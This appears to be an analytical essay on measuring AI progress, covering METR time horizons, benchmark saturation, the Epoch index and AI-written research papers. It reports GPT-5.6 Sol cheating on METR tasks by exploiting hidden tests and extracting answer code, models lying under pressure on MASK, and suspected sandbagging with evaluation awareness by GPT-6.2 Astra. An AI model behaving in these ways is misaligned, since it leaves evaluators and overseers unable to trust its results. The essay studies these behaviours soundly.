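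The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model usage, computing power for experiments and full web access. They completed all the engineering without human help. Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, and the reviewers were confident in their verdicts.

Most of the agents' problems were errors of judgement. They proposed directions much like those the original authors had taken, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They presented these negative results as real findings, although the experiments were too small to support them. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They also left more than half their money unspent and ignored limits on the paper's length.

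Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to send drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the results they already had. The reviewers' criticisms suggest that an automatic grader could recognise at least some bad research, so developers might be able to train models against one. Nobody knows whether such a grader would stay reliable if a model practised against it millions of times.

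The human judges knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Either could have biased them, but the papers were so weak that a moderate bias probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. Ordinary blind review avoids these biases, but it is noisy. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Blind review also lets a developer submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that gets in.

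Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's own agent software. That model failed in nearly all the same ways, so the results were probably not specific to one set-up. Still, two papers are a tiny sample. The models also all date from about the same time, so the study shows that their ability was low but can't show whether ability is improving.

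It also can't separate the effect of lacking an automatic check from the effect of the work's length. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites results from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that software scores. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents were from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones would do better. But the result still shows that agents can fall behind people on long tasks even where an automatic check exists, so the length of the work may explain some of the failure over six days.

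But Kirgis and colleagues list recent long experiments in which agents beat human experts at research with a fixed numerical target, such as training a small language model faster. We would expect this contrast with the rejected papers if automatic checks help a great deal. A fair test would compare agents on an open-ended question and a measurable one that take people equally long.

### Gains that experts can see

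The rejected papers show how far agents still fall short of the standard for acceptance. Researchers can tell whether systems are improving at expert-judged work only if experts judge older and newer models in the same way.

OpenAI's GDPval provides some evidence of progress on tasks without automatic checks. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, and each requires a finished piece of work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and graded the results without knowing who had produced them. According to Margondai and colleagues, graders rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the tasks. Performance had roughly tripled since the 2024 generation of models, which implies that those models met this standard in about one task in six.

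That is a big improvement in a year on work that required professionals to judge. The graders agreed with one another only to a limited extent, but random disagreement would tend to shrink the measured difference between old and new models, not create a threefold gain. But a shared preference for polished presentation could exaggerate the gain if newer models mainly produce neater documents. OpenAI also ran the evaluation itself and has an obvious interest in showing progress.

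Nobody outside the companies knows what the newer models were trained on. If a developer had trained its model on office documents with a language model as the grader, the improvement would partly answer Toner's question about new forms of grading. GDPval is therefore good evidence that progress reaches work that once needed slow human judgement, but much weaker evidence that this progress spilled over from mathematics and code.

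Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad show a smaller step away from automatic checks. In 2024, two Google systems together scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal standard, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed days of computation. A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, a gold-medal result, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit.

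A simple program can check a formal proof but not one written in ordinary English. The official judges certified the 2025 result, and the problems were new, so leaked answers probably don't explain it. The result extends progress beyond formally checked proofs, but not very far, because both kinds of proof require much of the same skill. We can learn little from success at proofs about whether practice at mathematics makes a system better at managing a shop.

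Running a business is beginning to look like a useful test of whether progress reaches tasks without automatic checks. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes experiments with vending-machine simulators, AI agents that organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The simulators can be misleading examples of such tasks, since a program can easily count a simulated company's money. In one of them, Vending-Bench, every model that Margondai and colleagues mention had runs with failures it couldn't recover from, even though the outcome was easy to score.

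### What happened to the prediction about deception

In the 2023 exchange, the engineer predicted that an AI system wouldn't be usefully good at deception because developers had no automatically graded benchmark for it. Researchers have since built dozens of benchmarks for deceptive behaviour and found plenty of it in models that developers had not meant to make deceptive.

One of these benchmarks, MASK, measures how often models lie under pressure. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems* reports results for 30 widely used models. The larger models tended to be less honest, but the size of the correlation depended on how the researchers measured honesty. They were therefore confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

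These results are evidence against the engineer's inference that models lack a behaviour if there is no benchmark for it. The models didn't need practice on MASK to lie, since they were already in wide use when the researchers tested them. But the engineer's prediction was about useful skill, and a model can lie often without lying well. A proper test of the prediction would measure how often models deceive people who are trying to catch them.

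Existing benchmarks provide less evidence about how skilled models are at deception. Researchers have focused almost entirely on whether models make false statements, and tests of strategic deception, in which a system misleads someone to reach a goal, are still at an early stage. Researchers also struggle to collect examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive, because a false statement may be an ordinary mistake. So the prediction looks wrong about whether deception would appear, but the evidence doesn't establish how good the models are at it.

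Even clear skill at deception wouldn't by itself refute the training claim, because a grader trained on human ratings may have accidentally rewarded convincing falsehoods.

The honesty result also gives reason to doubt that scaling improves everything. Larger models know more and solve harder problems, but on this evidence that has not made them more truthful under pressure. The result is an imperfect test of the training claim, though, because honesty is more an inclination than an ability.

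### A lag or a limit

A lower starting point delays forecast milestones much less than slower improvement does. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which could complete 39-minute software tasks about half the time. If that task length doubled every 218 days, AI systems would reach month-long tasks about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1 could really handle only tasks half as long, they would need one more doubling, which adds 0.6 years. If each doubling took twice as long, the delay would be another 4.8 years. A system that is somewhat worse at messy work may therefore be only months behind on it, if it is improving there at the same rate.

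The best reason to expect slower progress on tasks without automatic checks comes from a user of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He wrote in 2025 that he thought the model would beat him in a coding contest but couldn't do his job for even an hour. He argued that developers improve what they can measure, so the skills they don't measure aren't a random sample of all skills. Anyone who uses benchmark trends to predict progress on the unmeasured skills will probably expect too much. The user found it hard to say exactly what the model lacked, but suggested words such as "taste" and "agency".

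This argument is sound, and the rejected research papers look much like the problem he described. But it implies only that progress will be slower outside the benchmarks, not necessarily that there will be none. Another participant in the discussion suggested that developers might reasonably leave taste for later, because faster programming would speed up the rest of their research.

On balance, the evidence suggests that progress on tasks without automatic checks lags behind progress on tasks with them, rather than stopping at a fixed limit. Code quality improved between models, messier software tasks improved as fast as cleaner ones, and professionals judged newer models' work to be much better than that of models a year older. For code, it is well established that models perform worse on work that can't be checked automatically, but there is little evidence that they also improve more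 slowly. Nobody has yet measured the rate of improvement on open-ended research. It is also unclear how much of the progress is spillover from tasks with automatic checks and how much comes from graders that companies have not described.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to run their evaluation on more papers with newer models. Their design suits this question well because each new set of unpublished papers gives the agents problems they can't have seen. If the authors' scores rise, that will be evidence of a lag. If they stay at 1 or 2 out of 6 while agents keep improving at research with a numerical target, the case for a limit will become much stronger.

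## Reading a rate of progress from scores

A test can show that one system is better than another without showing how much better it is. If a new system solves every problem the old one solved and more, it scores higher however the problems are weighted. Saying that it is twice as good, or that progress was faster this year than last, requires comparing the sizes of gains. That works only if a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale.

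### Benchmark points are not equal units

How quickly scores rise depends on the mix of problems in a test as well as on the system's progress. Suppose a system's ability rises by exactly one level a year, and a test has 10 problems at level one, 10 at level two, 60 at level three and 20 at level four. If the system solves everything up to its own level, its yearly scores are 10, 20, 80 and 100, which looks like a slow start, a breakthrough and a slowdown. If the test instead had 40, 30, 20 and 10 problems at the four levels, the same system would score 40, 70, 90 and 100, and its progress would seem to slow every year.

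Benchmark designers seldom choose problems at random. Kwa and colleagues point out that HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam were filtered to keep problems that the best models of the time got wrong. This may leave many problems just beyond what current models can do, so that a slightly better model solves many of them at once. Scores can also jump when a model learns one technique that dozens of the problems require.

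Even with a perfect mix, there is more than one way to measure a gain. A rise from 50% to 60% is 10 percentage points, and a rise from 90% to 95% is 5. But many statisticians prefer to compare success rates in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a percentage can't go above 100. On that scale the second rise is larger, at 0.75 compared with 0.41 for the first.

Whether progress is speeding up can also depend on the scale. If yearly scores are 80%, 90% and 96%, the gains shrink from 10 percentage points to 6, but in log-odds they grow from 0.81 to 0.98.

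The right scale depends on what the score is used for. Someone who checks every answer and redoes the wrong ones saves work in proportion to the points gained, so a rise from 50% to 60% helps them more than a rise from 90% to 95%. Someone who needs ten correct answers in a row benefits much more from the rise from 90% to 95%, which increases their chance of success from 35% to 60%, than from the rise from 50% to 60%, which increases it from 0.1% to 0.6%.

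An ordinary benchmark can support a loose ranking of systems, or a claim that a system has solved a particular problem for the first time. It can't by itself show that a system is halfway to human level, or that progress has sped up or slowed down this year, because those claims require a point to represent the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale.

### Human working time as a unit

Much of the appeal of METR's time horizon is that it is measured in units of time, which are the same on every test. Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast, takes eight hours.

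Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that keeps one very slow person from dominating. For 21 tasks with no human timing, the researchers estimated the length. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results:

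p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

- p is the agent's chance of success.
- t is the human time for the task.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h.
- β is the log-odds the agent loses each time the task doubles in length.

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate. An 80% chance of success has log-odds of 1.39, so if β is 1, the agent reaches 80% on tasks that are 1.39 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, a factor of about 2.6. An agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours.

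Kwa and colleagues found a larger gap, with 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. That implies a β of only about 0.5 to 0.7, and means a 50% horizon of 4 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 40 to 60 minutes. If the same curve held at 99%, the horizon there would be a little over a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take far more tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

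A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of completing every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average would be no use to someone whose work resembles the tasks it always failed.

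### Doubling times

Between GPT-2 in 2019 and o3 in 2025, the 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds to 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found a nearly straight line, with the horizon doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizon is shorter but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published version 1.1 of the task suite. It had 228 tasks, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time now depended on both the suite version and the starting year.

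| Models included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (version 1.0 values for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, and a doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in that release, had a horizon of 320 minutes and needed about five more doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours. Those doublings would take 2.7 years at the slowest of the version 1.1 rates, 1.8 years at the middle one and 1.2 years at the fastest.

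Part of the difference comes from the new tasks. Version 1.1 lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 models by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%. The trend line became steeper because the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

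The starting year is harder to judge. There are good reasons to think that progress sped up in 2024, when developers began to train models heavily for long sequences of actions. But Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025, and they put little confidence in the trend they fitted to them. Trying several starting dates and reporting the steepest line is also a form of selection, much like posting the best of 20 answers.

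A forecast from about this time shows how quickly the choice matters. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she had raised her guess in case the recent, faster pace was real. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. By then Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

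Cotra's change of mind looks reasonable, but that one measurement wasn't enough to establish the rate. At a doubling every 196 days, the horizon would have been six or seven hours by then, which is within the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. The gain is less uncertain than that interval suggests, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise the horizons of both models. Cotra herself didn't take the 12 hours literally.

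### Whose hours, and on what work

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to solve problems from METR's own code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new contractor than by an experienced employee.

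An error like this matters little for the doubling time if it multiplies every task's length by the same factor, because the trend line moves up or down but keeps its slope. A reanalysis published in November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler), carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. METR's method counts only successful human attempts, and including failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. No variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

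Errors that grow or shrink with task length are more dangerous, and one of Kwa and colleagues' own checks contains an example. They calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks came with annotators' rough time estimates. The estimates for the shortest class of tasks came to about 4 minutes, but METR's contractors took an average of about 33 minutes each on four of them. The estimates for tasks of one to four hours were about right.

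On SWE-bench Verified, the horizon seemed to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Much of the apparent speed may have come from underestimating how long small repairs take. This mainly shortened the horizons of weaker models, which managed little beyond the easy tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than 6 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1's horizon was slightly longer on SWE-bench Verified.

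ErnestScribbler couldn't test for a similar bias in METR's main data. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year, but the correct final figure is 16. The horizon then doubled four times instead of three, so the doubling time was three months instead of four. This bias is hard to rule out for the longest tasks, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 in version 1.1 and estimated the others.

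A deeper objection is that task length may not be one coherent quantity. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems takes a person a thousand hours, but METR counts it as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. Long tasks are hard because later steps depend on earlier ones, and two eight-hour tasks can differ greatly in how much their steps depend on each other. Some very short tasks are also hard for models for other reasons. In the trial on METR's own code, one maintainer needed less than five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, and the models failed at this in all 30 attempts.

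Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The date on which AI reaches a one-month horizon therefore depends on the kind of task.

METR has since widened its tests, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon based on code would not have indicated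 either result.

Whether the trend carries over to ordinary work is still disputed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares it with OpenAI's figures on how its staff use AI, and finds that the 80% horizon on real research work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is the right kind of comparison, and it is evidence against reading METR's hours as hours of office work. But it covers only four months at one company. Staff may also hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which could keep the success rate at a given task length flat.

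### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another way to get a common unit is to combine many tests and estimate each test's difficulty from the models' results. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) describes the underlying work as combining 38 benchmarks into a single scale for 179 models.

The method resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams. It gives each model a number, C, for its capability. Each benchmark gets a number, D, for its difficulty and another, a, for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The log-odds of a model's score on a benchmark should then be a(C − D). Software searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the recorded scores.

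This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks. On the easy benchmark, an old model scores 50% and a middle one 88%, a gap of 2 in log-odds. On the hard benchmark, the middle model scores 12% and a new one 50%, also a gap of 2. The new model is therefore 4 above the old one, even though the easy test would be nearly useless for the new model and the hard test nearly useless for the old model.

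A one-point gap on the index always corresponds to the same change in log-odds on a given benchmark, so it is a more consistent unit than a raw percentage. But that consistency comes from the formula, and replacing log-odds with another reasonable scale would leave the models in much the same order with different distances between them. The zero and the size of a point are also arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean 20% more capability than a score of 125.

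In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reported that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The index draws on many tests, so a quirk in any one of them is unlikely to explain the speedup. The result is good evidence that leading models began improving faster on the kind of work that benchmarks contain.

The index's speed-up is weaker evidence of faster progress in general. Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning in the same period. If that training favoured the checkable problems that fill most benchmarks, the index would rise faster even if everything else improved at the old pace. The 90% figure also depends on the scale, since stretching the lower part of the scale would make the acceleration smaller.

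A second acceleration depends on which models are included. METR spent 11 weeks studying AI development inside Anthropic, and its November 2026 report used Anthropic's own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the report's finding that scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

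The chart included several models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the internal models rule out that explanation. They do weaken it, because it takes several later models to distinguish a single jump from a lasting change of pace. But outsiders can't test the internal models.

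Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the doubling applies only to the kinds of task that are easy to measure. She also reports METR's wider range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times.

### One ability or several

Rating each model with one number assumes that one number is enough. Zhu tested this on a different set of scores, from a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as high reasoning effort, so some models appear twice. Four of the twelve benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools.

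Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain such correlations. When the analysis allowed three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. The economic benchmarks didn't form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

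That supports a single index but doesn't show that a single ability lies behind it. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with reading skill because both increase with age. Benchmark scores might likewise rise together because newer models are better at everything, for several separate reasons. Release date accounted for about half the variation in Zhu's first factor. After Zhu removed the effect of date from every benchmark, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample was too small to measure this drop well, and the 95% interval ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

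Zhu also hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, and the average did better than the three factors when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, though those methods fitted less well overall.

For most purposes, one number captures most of the differences between today's models on these tests, but a buyer who cares about one kind of work should still look at the separate scores. A one-point gain on the index doesn't necessarily represent the same amount of progress at every level, because two benchmarks can rise together perfectly while both overstate progress over the same range.

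### What the public record says about compute

Leading models differ from their predecessors in computation, data, training methods and test settings all at once, yet people often attribute higher scores to computation alone. Researchers established the scaling laws for loss through controlled experiments, in which they changed computation and held the rest fixed. To separate these factors in leading models, an analyst needs at least a good number of models with known training computation and comparable scores.

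Costa looked for them and found very few. His audit covers 62 systems and 12 benchmarks, with evidence up to 12 August 2026. The audit is a single-author preprint. Costa selected the systems instead of sampling them, so his percentages describe the record he compiled and not the whole field.

| | Closed systems (27) | Open-weight systems (35) |
|---|---|---|
| With an estimate of training computation | 8 | 35 |
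| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

Seven points are enough to draw a line of horizon against computation, but not to establish what caused the trend, because computation, data and methods all improved during the limited period the systems come from. The missing data also follow a pattern, since no closed system from 2026 in the sample has an estimate of its computation. The line therefore ends before the period in which people most want to know whether scaling still works. Anyone who extends it assumes that companies' decisions about what to disclose are unrelated to how their models improved.

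A second weakness of the scores is that most of them come from one source. Of the 71 quantitative results in the record, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa squares each source's share, adds the squares and takes the inverse, which gives the number of equally large sources that would be just as concentrated. That number is 1.85, although the record names at least 16 sources. If METR's tasks favoured recent models, nearly three-quarters of the results would share the error. A neat line through those results would show that METR measures consistently, but an independent programme would still have to confirm the trend. Costa doesn't blame METR, because its openness about its tasks and their faults made the audit possible.

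The third finding is that the ratios between systems' horizons depend on the version of the test. Costa compared the logarithms of the horizons for seven systems measured under both versions 1.0 and 1.1, and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. The slope would have been 1 if the new version had lengthened every horizon by the same percentage. A slope of 1.206 means that a model whose horizon was twice another's on the old version had a horizon about 2.3 times the other's on the new one.

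Changing the tasks changes the measured rate of progress even when the models stay the same. Dividing the old doubling times by 1.206 turns 165 days into 137 and 109 days into 90, close to the 131 and 89 that METR reported for the new version. Nearly all of the faster progress in version 1.1 therefore comes from the change of tasks. The new suite may well measure horizons better. But an analyst who used old horizons for early models and new ones for late models would attribute some of the effect of changing the tasks to whatever grew in the meantime, including computation.

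Unequal units are also a problem when linking two versions of a test. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with more answer options. The slope was 0.976 in log-odds, so the harder test seemed to lower every score by about the same amount on that scale. But the slope was 1.312 in percentages and 1.984 in logarithms of the scores. Six systems are too few to settle much. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 23 systems for this pair and about 31 for the two METR versions.

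His findings show that the public record of leading models isn't enough to determine how much of the gain computation caused. They aren't evidence that computation doesn't help. Companies have better records, and METR saw some of Anthropic's. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that the recent acceleration was not due to faster growth in training computation. Computation could still have caused much of the progress. If it grew by the same factor every year while the gains in score doubled, that growth could explain the old pace but not the doubling.

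METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI in research. Rodriguez reports that the public version leaves out most of the reasoning behind that number, so for now readers have to take it largely on trust.

### What a dated forecast has to state

Costa lists six things that a forecast should report, including its sources and a plan for checking it against later results. A reader needs five of them just to tell what would make the forecast right or wrong.

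- The target. "Month-long software tasks, at 50% success, by a model that the public can use" is a target. "Human-level AI" is not one until somebody says which humans and which work.
- The unit. A forecast in hours has to say whose hours they are, because a contractor and a maintainer can differ by a factor of 18.
- The version. METR replaced version 1.0 two weeks after Cotra made her forecast, and added much longer tasks in November. A forecast for the end of 2026 needs to name the version that will decide it, or a rule for converting one version to another.
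- The protocol. This covers the harness, the budget, the number of attempts and the scoring. Any of these can change the result, as the harness did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.
- The assumption that carries the line past the data. For a time horizon, this might be that the doubling time since 2023 will hold for five more doublings, on tasks longer than any the suite now measures well.

The last item deserves the most space, because the error bars around a fitted line don't include it. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval about two years wide for when AI would be able to do month-long software tasks. They warned that the interval left out most of their uncertainty, which was about whether the trend would change and whether it applied to real work. A forecaster can show this uncertainty by giving the date under at least one rival assumption. Starting from Opus 4.5, the time horizon would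 reach one month in mid-2028 if it doubled every 196 days, and in early 2027 if it doubled every 89 days.

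## What can be claimed when tests are saturated

Both dates come from extending a trend that METR measured on tasks the best models have since mostly mastered. A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that their results no longer show the differences between them or the limits of what they can do.

Within about five years, models saturated MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and AI companies stopped reporting their scores on it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives scores of 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 93%.

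### What a high score still supports

A model that scores 90% on MMLU can answer most questions of that kind, provided the answers didn't leak into its training data. The score is a lower bound on the model's ability, and it remains valid when better models are released.

A full score doesn't put an upper bound on a model's ability. If two models both get full marks on a test of 100 sound questions, one may barely manage the hardest of them while the other could also pass a much harder test. Their scores are the same, so the test can't rank them either.

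Small gaps between scores near the ceiling are hard to interpret. Lee suggests that the remaining differences on MMLU could be random noise. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so luck in the choice of questions would rarely produce a gap of two points, but different prompts or different guesses on the faulty questions could.

A saturated test can't show the rate of progress either, because scores near 100% flatten out even when models keep improving steadily in log-odds.

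Testers can sometimes still rank models by measuring something besides accuracy. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players on ARC-AGI-3. A later model that also scores close to 100% could still use fewer actions or cost less to run. That would show that it is more efficient at these puzzles, but not whether it could solve harder ones.

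Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, argues on the organisation's podcast that even a test that is saturated on the day of its release is useful, because it gives people a number where they previously had only an impression that models had become good at something. That is a fair defence of the work that went into the test, but the number is only a lower bound on the models' ability.

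### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. The original Tier 4 had 50. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version with 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

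The correction can't explain much of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and impossible to pass, the highest possible score was 58%, and a score of 5% meant solving about 9% of the sound problems. (The share of faulty problems in Tier 4 alone may have been different.) The rise would then be from about 9% to 97.6%, instead of from 5%.

Astra then solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The result is strong evidence that Astra can solve very hard problems with definite answers. It doesn't show how far Astra's ability exceeds what Tier 4 requires, so Tier 4 can't measure how much the next model improves.

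### Time horizons above 16 hours

To estimate a model's 50% time horizon, METR needs long tasks that the model often fails. If the model passes nearly all the long tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the longest ones, at a point that depends on a handful of failures.

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on more than 80% of METR's tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the model's horizon, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. The longest tasks in the suite took people about 30 hours.

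In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

One outside estimate, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, started from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and extrapolated to 87 hours for Mythos Preview. METR's result is consistent with both 17 and 87 hours. The higher figure would mean nearly three doublings since Opus 4.6, and the lower one only half a doubling, so the test can't establish whether progress sped up that spring.

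GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June, caused a different problem because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

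| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

Each rule has a fault that more runs wouldn't fix. Scoring the attempts as failures gives too low a figure if Sol could have done some of the tasks without a shortcut. Scoring them as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do, although a security team would want to know that it can break into a test. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which METR most needs at this level.

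METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That seems a reasonable basis for a decision about risk, but a judgment that relies partly on the trend can't also be new evidence for it.

### Whether tests can still rule out dangerous abilities

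A saturated test no longer sets an upper bound on a model's abilities, and this matters most for safety. AI companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that it lacks certain dangerous abilities, and a test can show this only if the model fails it.

In early 2026 a METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity, argued that if progress continued at its current rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in the leading systems. Developers can build harder benchmarks, but each generation costs more and takes longer, and a benchmark may be saturated before it is finished.

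The staff member's example was a set of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. That estimate may be high. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, and at that rate 3,200 hours would cost $160,000. To reach a million, METR would have to pay over $300 an hour or pay for many more hours, perhaps because some people fail and others have to try again.

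Even a million dollars is little compared with what AI companies spend on training. Time and willing people may be harder to find than money. One attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 at METR's minimum rate, but Lee points out that many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to spend several weeks on it.

Upper bounds on capability are even less reliable when models recognise tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's newest models scored slightly lower than earlier ones on some of its biological tests, and that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. He worries that the models may be deliberately underperforming. There is no proof of this, but lower scores are less reassuring while it remains possible.

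### Asking the people who use the models

One of Anthropic's safety thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works only remotely. Opus 4.6 got the highest possible results on the tests that had ruled this out for earlier models, so Anthropic surveyed 16 of its own researchers, who said the model couldn't fully automate that work.

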